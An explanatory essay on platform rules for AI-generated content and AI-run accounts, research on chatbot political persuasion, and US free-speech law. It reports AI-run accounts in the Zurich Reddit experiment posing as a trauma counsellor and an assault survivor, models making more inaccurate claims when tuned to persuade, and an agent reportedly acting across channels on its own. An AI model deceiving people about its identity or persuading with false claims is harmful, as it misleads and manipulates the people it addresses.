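# Restricting the Access of AI Systems and AI-Generated Content to Public Platforms and Persuasion Channels

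## What is being restricted, and who decides

Social media platforms, email and telephone networks now carry large amounts of AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some of it comes from people who use an AI model as a tool, and some from accounts run entirely by a program. Estimates of the volume come mostly from companies with a product to sell. etailment's *AI Slop* (2026) cites the detection company Pangram's estimate that 41% of long LinkedIn posts are machine-written, and the video company Kapwing's estimate that 21% of YouTube's feed is AI-generated. Restrictions on this material range from a small label under a picture to a complete ban. Supporters want them to prevent deception and to keep AI-generated material from flooding these channels. Critics worry that restrictions will harm people who write with a model's help and people whom a detector mistakes for a machine.

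AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video made wholly or mostly by a generative model, regardless of who posts it. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that takes a series of actions, such as posting or sending email, without a person approving each one. An AI-run account is one whose posts and replies are chosen and sent by an agent. The account holder is the person or organisation responsible for the account, and the platform operator is the company, foundation or volunteer that runs the service and sets its rules.

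### Content, actor and behaviour

A rule can target content (a model made this), an actor (an agent runs this account) or behaviour (flooding, coordination, deception). Any of these can easily occur without the others, but people tend to treat them as one problem because all three may appear together in a large spam operation.

Suppose an illustrator makes a picture of a harbour with an image model and posts it on her own account. The content is AI-generated, but the actor is human and the behaviour is ordinary. Now suppose an AI agent runs an account that posts a quotation from Montaigne every morning. The actor is a machine, though a person wrote every word it posts. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) describes a real case of deceptive behaviour without any AI. On 11 September 2014, seemingly unconnected Twitter accounts spread false news of a chemical accident in St. Mary Parish,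 Louisiana, with videos, a dedicated website and alarming messages to officials and the media. The accounts belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" whose staff posed as ordinary users. A ban on AI-generated content would not have applied to this campaign.

François devised her scheme for disinformation, and her "manipulative actors" are people and governments running covert campaigns. This category does not depend on whether a program runs the account, since the Montaigne agent deceives nobody and a military propagandist is human. Her description of deceptive behaviour applies directly to AI. She writes that the purpose of such behaviour is to give a few actors the apparent impact of many, and platform operators can act against it without judging any message. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it did so because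 the people behind them had coordinated and used fake accounts, regardless of what they had posted.

Platforms also make mistakes when they enforce behaviour rules. On 17 October 2026, during a day of nationwide demonstrations, Meta's security system suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, an anti-Trump group, for about 90 minutes. According to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*, a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, and the system classified this as bot traffic. Meta's final explanation cited only the tool's reading, not the group's posts.

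Operators also define the targets of restriction differently, or not at all. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the public rules of 40 popular platforms in spring 2025 and found that only nine defined AI-generated content or a related concept. TikTok's definition covered anything that machine learning had "generated or modified", while the art site Pixiv counted only works in which AI did all or most of the production. A photograph with an AI-retouched sky would therefore meet TikTok's definition but not Pixiv's. Automated accounts are also hard to define. *Not all who are bots are evil* (Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues, 2022) notes that Twitter relied on a vague definition based on posting frequency, and that its systems occasionally classed human users as bots.

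### A short history

Platform operators fought automation long before generative models. After the Russian campaign around the 2016 US election, Facebook expanded its security work beyond hacking, spam and scams to include covert political manipulation. In 2018 it introduced a policy against coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or whether they are connected. Alarm about political bots went beyond the evidence. Makhortykh and colleagues write of "moral panics", and Hybrid CoE (2021), a European centre that studies hybrid threats, reported that influencers with millions of followers, rather than bots or fake accounts, amplified most viral disinformation in 2020.

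ChatGPT's release in late 2022 turned attention to content. Six days later, Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, banned ChatGPT's answers (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023, *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?*). The large social platforms chose labels instead. According to Miguel's factsheet for the research group EU DisinfoLab (2023, updated June 2024), platforms jointly pledged to fight deceptive election deepfakes, YouTube began requiring disclosure of realistic AI-generated content, and Meta announced that from July 2024 it would stop removing manipulated media unless it broke some other rule.

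Cheap autonomous agents arrived in early 2026. OpenClaw, agent software that people run on their own computers, reached millions of installations within days, according to *Agents Unleashed*. Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and humans may only watch, appeared alongside it. Some people appear to have got in by posing as agents (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). By July, the social network X was posting live updates on its campaign against chatbot spam (Montti, 2026, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*).

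### Why Stack Overflow banned the answers

Stack Overflow's moderators publicly gave two reasons for their 2022 ban on ChatGPT. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* reported that they considered ChatGPT right too rarely, so its answers harmed people looking for correct ones. ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* quotes them as saying that the volunteers who check quality were swamped by thousands of answers that looked plausible until someone with subject knowledge read them closely.

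The labour argument is the stronger of the two. When Xu and colleagues compared human and ChatGPT answers, the human ones scored about 10% better overall, a modest gap measured on a model from 2022. Whatever the gap in quality, a reviewer may need many minutes to find the error in an answer that took seconds to produce. This imbalance also explains why the moderators enforced a rule about content against account holders, which otherwise seems odd. They adopted the rule because of flooding. They announced that they would be "dealing with users, rather than individual posts" and would sanction people even where the posts were otherwise acceptable, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT Banned From Coding Q&A Forum Stack Overflow for Wrong Answers* (2022).

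### The channels

A persuasion channel is any route by which a message can reach people and influence them. François's scheme leaves out these routes, and Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposes adding distribution to it. The main channels differ enough that a sensible rule for one can be useless or harsh in another.

| Channel | Reach | How easily the recipient can ignore it | Who controls entry |
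|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | A handful of people or many millions, depending on followers and ranking | Easily, by scrolling on | The platform operator |
| Group or forum | Its members and visitors | Fairly easily, though members chose to be there | Moderators, within the operator's rules |
| Private message | One person or a small chat, but a sender can repeat it thousands of times | Less easily: it arrives with a notification and seems to expect a reply | The operator and the recipient's own settings |
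| Email | Anyone whose address the sender has | Easily, once noticed | Many separate mail providers, through their filters |
| Phone call | One person at a time, in parallel if a machine speaks | Least easily: the phone rings | Telephone companies |
| Advertising | As many people as the budget buys | Varies: a banner easily, an unskippable video hardly | The company that sells the space |

In August 2019, after Chinese state-controlled media had bought advertisements against the Hong Kong protests, Twitter barred such media from advertising but let them keep posting, as François describes. They could still reach their followers but could no longer pay to reach people who didn't follow them.

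Agents can already move between channels. *Agents Unleashed* repeats one user's claim that his OpenClaw agent registered a phone number by itself, connected to a voice service and called him in the morning to ask what was up. The claim is unverified, but the steps are ordinary, and a platform operator who bars agents from a feed cannot stop them from using the phone.

### From a label to a ban

The mildest restriction is a label, which adds information without changing the post or limiting who sees it. Demotion leaves a post or account up but reduces how many people see it. Gao and colleagues found that Medium, a site for long-form writing, keeps fully AI-generated articles online but excludes them from its recommendations. Demonetisation also leaves content up, but denies its creator a share of advertising or other revenue. YouTube has done this to repetitive, low-effort videos.

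Operators combine these measures. Instagram demotes realistic AI-generated posts that lack a label by no longer recommending them, and restores their reach once the creator adds one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Instagram to stop recommending unlabeled realistic AI-generated posts*. Clarke (2026) reported in *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* that a similar rule covers entire profiles of AI-generated influencers that do not disclose what they are.

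Stricter measures apply more often to accounts. A registration rule requires automated accounts to be identified as such. When Makhortykh and colleagues surveyed nine platforms in 2020 and 2021, Telegram and Wikipedia required these accounts to have the word "bot" in their names, and the messaging service Viber made developers register them on a separate platform. Human verification instead puts the burden on people, who may be asked for an identity document or for proof of personhood, a method of showing that a unique human is behind an account, ideally without revealing who. A rate limit caps how much an account may do in a given time. Discord set separate limits for bots. Some communities on the discussion site Reddit allow each user one AI-generated post a week, according to *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026).

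Removal takes down a particular post or account after a person or system has ruled against it. An outright ban forbids a whole class of content or accounts in advance, including good examples. Of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues studied, 18 labelled AI-generated content or had rules on disclosing it, six limited what it could earn, and only two, Stack Overflow and the review site Yelp, banned it sitewide.

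The order from mild to strict is approximate. A limit of one post a week doesn't hinder a hobbyist but makes spamming unworkable, while heavy demotion can remove nearly all of an account's audience without its holder learning why.

Some evidence on the strictest measure, a ban, comes from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Eighteen of its communities had announced bans on generative AI by April 2023. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the weekly change in activity in these communities with that in similar communities without a ban. Questions rose by 13% on average, the share of questions that got an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%, and the number of answers per question stayed the same. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science, technology,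 engineering and mathematics. Earlier work by Wang and Zheng, which Ma and colleagues discuss, found that questions and answers both declined after the ban in communities that Stack Overflow dominates.

These communities chose whether to ban, so the cause remains somewhat uncertain even after careful matching. Ma and colleagues' explanation is plausible: a ban attracts people who want another person's experience, but people wait longer for answers that a model would have given reliably.

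### Who decides

Commercial operators make most of these decisions, and many have a stake in AI themselves. Seventeen of the 40 platforms in Gao and colleagues' sample offered users their own AI tools. DevClass reported in *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* that Stack Exchange tested machine-written answers while Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated content from users remained in place. The test answers stayed hidden until community members had checked and edited them.

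On other services, volunteers decide. On Reddit, the moderators of each community, or subreddit, write its rules. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of more than 300,000 subreddits and found that 1.2% had a rule on AI in November 2024, more than double the number in July 2023. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share was 17%. The concerns moderators most often stated were quality and authenticity. The rules vary widely. Many art communities ban AI images, while r/aianimeart accepts only AI images.

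Administrators of independent servers have even wider powers. Mastodon is a social network of separately run servers that exchange posts. Each server's administrator controls who may register, moderates what members write and can cut off another server completely, according to *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025). *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026) describes how Bluesky, another decentralised network, splits hosting, feed selection and moderation among different parties. A post that one party hides may therefore remain available through another.

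Companies and volunteer moderators can also disagree about the same rule. In 2023, the company behind Stack Overflow told moderators across its network that they could no longer act on a post merely because it looked AI-generated or a detection tool had flagged it, according to *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*. Moderators went on strike. After negotiations, the company agreed to let them remove AI-generated posts, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024). Both sides had reasonable concerns, since detection makes mistakes and the volunteers had to read the posts.

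AI developers restrict content before it is posted, through their models' usage policies. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) reproduces an older OpenAI policy that prohibited users of the image generator DALL·E from making images of politicians, ballot boxes or protests, or unsolicited bulk content. Such a policy applies to every channel, but it restricts satirists as well as propagandists, and it does not bind someone who runs a freely available model on a home computer.

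Government rules can apply to everyone. California's bot law, which François quotes, makes it unlawful to use a bot with intent to mislead another person about its artificial identity, in order to deceive that person about the content and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law therefore restricts bots only when they are used deceptively, and it does not restrict the Montaigne agent.

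A private rule and a state law raise different questions even when their wording is identical. An operator that refuses AI-generated posts is choosing what kind of platform to run, and the people it turns away can publish elsewhere. Stack Overflow defends its rule in roughly this way, saying that anyone who wants an AI's answer can get one. Users can fairly ask whether such a rule is clear, whether the operator applies it evenly and whether it suits the community. A law applies to the speaker on every site and carries a penalty, and constitutional and human-rights guarantees of free expression bind the state in ways that they mostly do not bind a company. François warns that governments inclined to regulate content struggle to define what is harmful, and that human rights law protects much of the content they want to restrict.

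A forum may exclude machine-written posts simply because its members dislike them, but a legislature that respects free expression needs to name a harm and show that the messages cause it. This contrast weakens as a forum's operator grows. Being free to publish elsewhere was little help to the No Kings organisers on the afternoon of their demonstrations, when their supporters were on Instagram.

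## How far AI-written messages change minds

In a large survey cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned that people will use AI to manipulate public opinion. A restriction based on this concern needs evidence that AI-generated messages change minds, and evidence of how much and for how long. Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence since 2025, though nearly all of it comes from paid participants chatting in a survey window.

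### Conversations with paid volunteers

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest set of experiments. In them, 76,977 UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average shift was 9.4 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the shift produced by OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

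These points measure how much people agree with a proposal, not how they vote. Someone who moves from 35 to 44 still opposes it.

In a related *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran four experiments around the 2024 US presidential race, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Three to five rounds of chat moved voters more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Pro-Trump bots moved Harris voters toward Trump, and pro-Harris bots moved Trump voters toward Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that real political settings may not produce the same effect.

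Neither study set the models against skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers randomly matched each participant with a human or an AI model and did not say which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The strongest humans had good reason to try hard, since the best in each group stood to win £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time.

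| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. (The last lead comes from a comparison within a single experiment, so that row adds up to a slightly higher AI total than the others.)

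Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the team questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A campaign that held such conversations in spring would retain little of their effect by an autumn vote.

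For rule-makers, ordinary campaign material may be a more useful comparison than champion debaters. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues ran two experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, a chatbot raised support for policies that help undocumented immigrants by 0.36 on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher raised it by 0.35. More than half of each effect remained after five weeks. In the second, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds did at least as well as the chatbot. But in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), seven newer models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with larger effects when they argued for the Democratic position.

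AI can also move people to act. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. When the team offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, it could detect neither effect. Five of the same researchers found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) that AI conversations raised the share of people signing a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. They found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, so a model's score on opinion questions is a poor guide to how many people it could get to sign, give or turn up.

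### The experiment on r/changemyview

One experiment took place outside a survey, on people who had not agreed to take part. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). Team members reviewed the replies before posting them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported more than a thousand comments in total.

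PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. This figure deserves little weight. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the university said the results would not be published, so the claim never passed peer review. The setting was also unusually favourable, since people go to r/changemyview to have their opinions challenged.

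The researchers ran the experiment without asking the forum's members for consent. They also broke the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI use and automated accounts, as The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* notes. Their bots posed as a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a survivor of sexual assault, among others, so anyone who replied to the supposed survivor with their own experience was confiding in a program.

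The researchers apologised to the moderators for breaking the rules but argued that the importance of the topic justified it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. They had a point about the evidence, because a survey cannot show how people respond in a live argument they chose to enter. But they could have asked the moderators, who said they had helped more than a dozen research teams before. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had used data from the forum to study persuasion without experimenting on people who had not consented, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

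The university at first stood by its approval of the study, though it gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It later said it would investigate. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

The false identities matter for rules as well as for research ethics. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot persuaded people equally well whether it called itself a human or an AI, but the false identity was only a claim to be human. An AI that invents a history of assault claims a kind of authority that the laboratory studies did not test and that readers cannot check.

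### Why the messages work, and what that costs in accuracy

The best predictor of how much a model changes people's minds is the number of factual claims it makes. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The researchers gave their models one of eight instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to reframe the issue in moral terms, or to use the listening techniques of skilled canvassers, made it less persuasive than that basic instruction did.

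In the 2026 experiments, an AI model without limits replied in under a second with 294 words on average, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The coached debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell to about 12 per conversation and its lead over the debaters disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because participants were randomly assigned to the limited or unlimited AI. But the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, which leaves some doubt about the cause.

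When Lin and colleagues told a model to use no facts, it became much less persuasive, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two 2025 studies.

Personalisation, or fitting arguments to what the sender knows about the recipient, matters much less than people fear. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing it, including training on participants' age, gender and party. These increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

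These two groups disagree about whether a conversation with an AI persuades people more than a single written message. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction. In the accepted manuscript of their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word message by the model GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. The second result comes from a very large sample, so it probably deserves more weight, but the first is a reason not to assume that chatbots are always more persuasive than written messages.

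Developers can also train a model to persuade during post-training, which follows its initial training on a large mass of text. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times more computing power in the initial training would add about 1.6 points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart.

In another test the team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a freely available Llama model, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model.

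Making the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts in its arguments, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. With the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, warn that chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing positions.

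False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model seems to run short of good claims when it has to produce dozens in a few minutes. Listeners rarely notice the false ones. In the 2026 experiments, whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

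This makes it hard to legislate against persuasion as a harm. Even if an operator could remove every false claim, much of the persuasion would remain, and it would consist of people changing their minds after hearing relevant facts, which is how political argument is supposed to work. A rule could target false claims, pretending to be someone else, or buying influence on a scale that opponents can't match. It is easier to justify treating any of these as a harm than persuasion itself.

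### From the survey window to the feed

A political message has to reach people before they can accept it. Chen and colleagues base their analysis on the distinction between these two steps and criticise earlier research for measuring only acceptance. Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour and talked for a median of 14 minutes, but on a feed the same person can scroll past a message in a second. In the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin argues that researchers have concentrated on how persuasive a message is and neglected how many people see it.

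When Chen and colleagues included the cost of getting people's attention, they estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. They still concluded that chatbots probably did not pose a substantial threat at the time, because campaigns cannot get more voters to talk to a chatbot as easily as they can buy more advertising. Models have since become more persuasive, which would lower the cost per persuaded voter but would not by itself get more people to talk to a chatbot.

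Hackenburg and colleagues cite disclosures by developers and researchers, including a September 2026 threat report by the AI developer Anthropic, as evidence that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations. But they give no figure for how many people answered, kept talking or changed their minds. A count of messages sent would not show how many people were persuaded either, because one account may send thousands that nobody reads.

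Developers' own risk ratings have not always filled this gap. OpenAI rated political persuasion a "medium risk" for its o1 model, based mainly on how persuasive raters thought its messages were. Chen and colleagues object that such impressions rarely match the measured effect on opinion. Even a good measurement of that effect would not show how many people the messages reach.

The Zurich experiment offers a small piece of field evidence on whether AI-written messages reach readers at all. Reddit's automatic spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the team's 34 accounts, meaning that they hid the accounts' posts without telling the people who ran them, according to a repost of 404 Media's report. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reported that the team disclosed 13 accounts, which matches the number left. Most of the accounts therefore failed to reach readers, the first step of persuasion,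 however good their arguments were. A small academic team ran them, though, and a well-funded operation might evade the filters more often.

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and they start these conversations themselves. A company that tilted its chatbot towards one party could therefore reach many more willing listeners than a network of AI-run accounts on a social platform. Restrictions on posts or accounts would not apply to these conversations.

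### A hypothetical election

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on reach. Imagine an election with one million voters. A campaign's chatbot talks to 2% of them, or 20,000 people, and raises its candidate's share of the vote among them by 3 percentage points. The candidate gains 600 votes. Across the whole electorate that is a gain of 0.06 points:

change in the total = share of voters who converse × shift among those who converse

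0.02 × 3 points = 0.06 points

The shift is 3 points throughout the table, while the reach varies. The last column shows the result if the conversations took place months before the vote and 15% of the effect survived, about the proportion that survived in the September 2026 follow-up.

| Share of voters who converse | Change in the total | Votes gained per million | Votes left months later |
|---|---|---|---|
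| 0.1% | 0.003 points | 30 | about 5 |
| 2% | 0.06 points | 600 | 90 |
| 10% | 0.3 points | 3,000 | 450 |
| 30% | 0.9 points | 9,000 | 1,350 |

The 3-point figure is invented. Replacing it with the 12.9 points from the 2026 experiments would be wrong, because those experiments measured agreement with a policy, and a change in agreement may not change a vote. The table also assumes that the other side does nothing. If both campaigns run equally good chatbots and reach the same number of people, most of the gains cancel out.

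In the preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) make the sceptics' case. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news however much AI others use, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to achieve at scale. Their forecast is consistent with laboratory findings that effects fade quickly, and with the fact that influencers outdid bots in spreading disinformation in 2020. They acknowledge that AI makes content cheaper to produce for groups with few resources, and that governments may build their preferred narratives into the models they control.

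Small effects can still decide close contests. In the hypothetical election, if every new supporter came from a single rival, a chatbot with 2% reach would change the gap between the two candidates by 1,200 votes and could reverse any result closer than that. A late advertisement or a rainy polling day could also reverse a close result, so this possibility is not unique to AI. It does suggest that timing matters, because the effects of conversations in the last week would have had little time to fade.

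Another reply is that campaigns can repeat their messages. A person may talk to the same chatbot every day for months, and nobody in the 2026 experiments did that with a persuasive one. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversation among the questions for future research. The figures in the table's months-later column are much too low if each conversation renews the effect of the last, but they may be about right if people get bored or stop listening.

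The total number of people persuaded also matters less when a campaign needs only a few. A fraudster may need only one person to pay. If 1,000 people responded as those in the petition experiment did, their conversations would produce about 197 extra signatures, which might be plenty for a local campaign.

### Restricting channels and restricting content

The same multiplication helps to compare restrictions. Rules about content mostly try to reduce the shift, but the evidence that they work is weak. Labels, for instance, do not make messages less persuasive, according to *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Removing false claims is worthwhile for its own sake, but a model can persuade with true ones.

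Rules about channels reduce reach. If an operator halves the number of people a chatbot can contact, it halves the total effect, and nobody has to judge what the messages say. But such a rule treats all senders alike. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. A cap on contacts would restrict these groups as much as it restricts a covert operation, and might restrict them more, since a covert operation can open new accounts.

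An operator could also limit the speed and length of an AI-run account's messages. In the 2026 experiments, these limits cut the shift by about 4 points, more than the debaters gained from coaching. But under these limits the AI still did as well as the coached debaters, and even at a human pace it can talk to thousands of people at once. An operator who limits speed would therefore also need to limit the number of conversations.

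Posts can still matter more than conversations. The static message in the 2025 study moved readers about two-thirds as far as the conversation did. If a post on a feed moved its readers as far as that message did, it would need only one and a half times as many attentive readers to match the conversation's total effect, and a popular post can reach thousands of times as many people as a private chat. But this comparison depends on how many people read attentively, and an operator can count how many people were shown a post much more easily than how many read 200 words about housing policy to the end.

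## Whose freedom of expression is at stake when a machine writes

Suppose a tenants' group in an American city sets an AI agent to argue for rent control on a social network. A company's model writes the posts, the network carries them and residents read them. If the city bans such posts, the group, the company, the network and the residents might each claim that the city has restricted their freedom of expression. Some scholars have asked whether the agent itself could have such a claim. These claims vary greatly in strength, and a rule can infringe one party's freedom without affecting the others'.

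Most writing on this question concerns the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which stops the government, but not private companies, from restricting speech. If a law restricts protected speech because of its message, an American court will usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Laws rarely survive this test, as AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* notes. A law that burdens speech only as a side effect faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. Branum (2026) points out in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* that the choice between these tests often decides the case. If a law restricts nobody's speech, the government needs much less justification, which is why some supporters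 of strict AI laws argue that AI output is not protected speech.

Some messages are unprotected no matter who writes them. Sunstein's *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024) lists bribery, extortion and false commercial advertising among them. The city could therefore ban the group from using its agent for fraud without deciding who was speaking.

### The AI system

The case for giving free speech rights to the machine itself is mostly about future machines. Massaro and Norton (2016) argued in *Siri-ously?* that American free speech law contains surprisingly few barriers to protecting "strong AI", meaning hypothetical machines that can think. Judges have often justified free speech by its value to listeners and by the danger of government suppression, and neither reason requires a human speaker. Massaro, Norton and Kaminski later described a "surprising lack of humanness"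 at the core of the doctrine in *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0*.

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that AI systems do not gain constitutional rights just because they contribute to culture and Americans can learn from them. The same is true of Belgians, yet the Supreme Court has held that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. A federal appeals court also ruled that a talking cat was not a "person" and so had no protection under the Bill of Rights. Giving software rights would also raise the unresolved question of whether a model with a million identical copies is one speaker or a million.

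Corporations have speech rights even though they are not human either, but Salib argues that these rights derive from the people inside the company. The New York Times can defend its columns in court because its journalists would otherwise lose their protection by working for a corporation. An AI system is not an association of people, so it cannot gain speech rights in this way.

The machine's own claim to freedom of expression therefore fails under current law. Massaro and Norton's reasoning about listeners matters more, and they acknowledge that listeners' interests can justify regulating nonhuman speech as well as protecting it.

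### The platform operator

The network's claim is the best established, largely because of *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media companies could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back without upholding the laws or striking them down, because the lower courts had not properly examined whether the laws were unconstitutional in most of their applications. To guide those courts, a majority also explained that the First Amendment protects the editorial choices a platform makes when it ranks, labels and removes posts under its own standards. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, relies heavily on this explanation but concedes that it was not strictly necessary to the ruling.

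The tenants' group therefore cannot invoke the First Amendment against the network for removing the agent's posts. A state would interfere with the network's own expression if it ordered the network to carry the posts or, less obviously, to remove them. Similarly, a state ban on AI images would override the editorial choice of r/aianimeart, which accepts only AI images, just as a law forcing art communities that exclude them to accept them would override theirs.

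Barthold uses *Hurley* (1995) to answer the objection that a platform does not endorse the billions of posts that pass through its filters the way a magazine editor endorses an article. In that case, the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade who had let almost anyone march but excluded a gay, lesbian and bisexual group. By this reasoning, an editor can combine many voices without editing what each one says.

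*Moody* left open two questions that bear on AI. The majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online, without any content standards. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether moderation is still expressive when an AI tool does it. She thought a human decision to exclude a certain message could be expressive even if an AI tool carries it out. But she doubted that any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell a large language model to remove "hateful" content and leave it to work out what is hateful.

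Her doubt implies that an operator using AI to remove AI-generated content may have a weaker constitutional claim if it just tells the model to "remove slop" than if it has written down what it excludes and why.

### The developer

The company that built the model can make the same argument as the operator. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argues in Lawfare that a developer who selects training data and fine-tunes a model resembles a publisher who hires reporters and sets a newspaper's editorial direction. Barthold adds an example from early 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. People blamed Google, evidently because they saw the pictures as the result of Google's choices, and Google changed the system.

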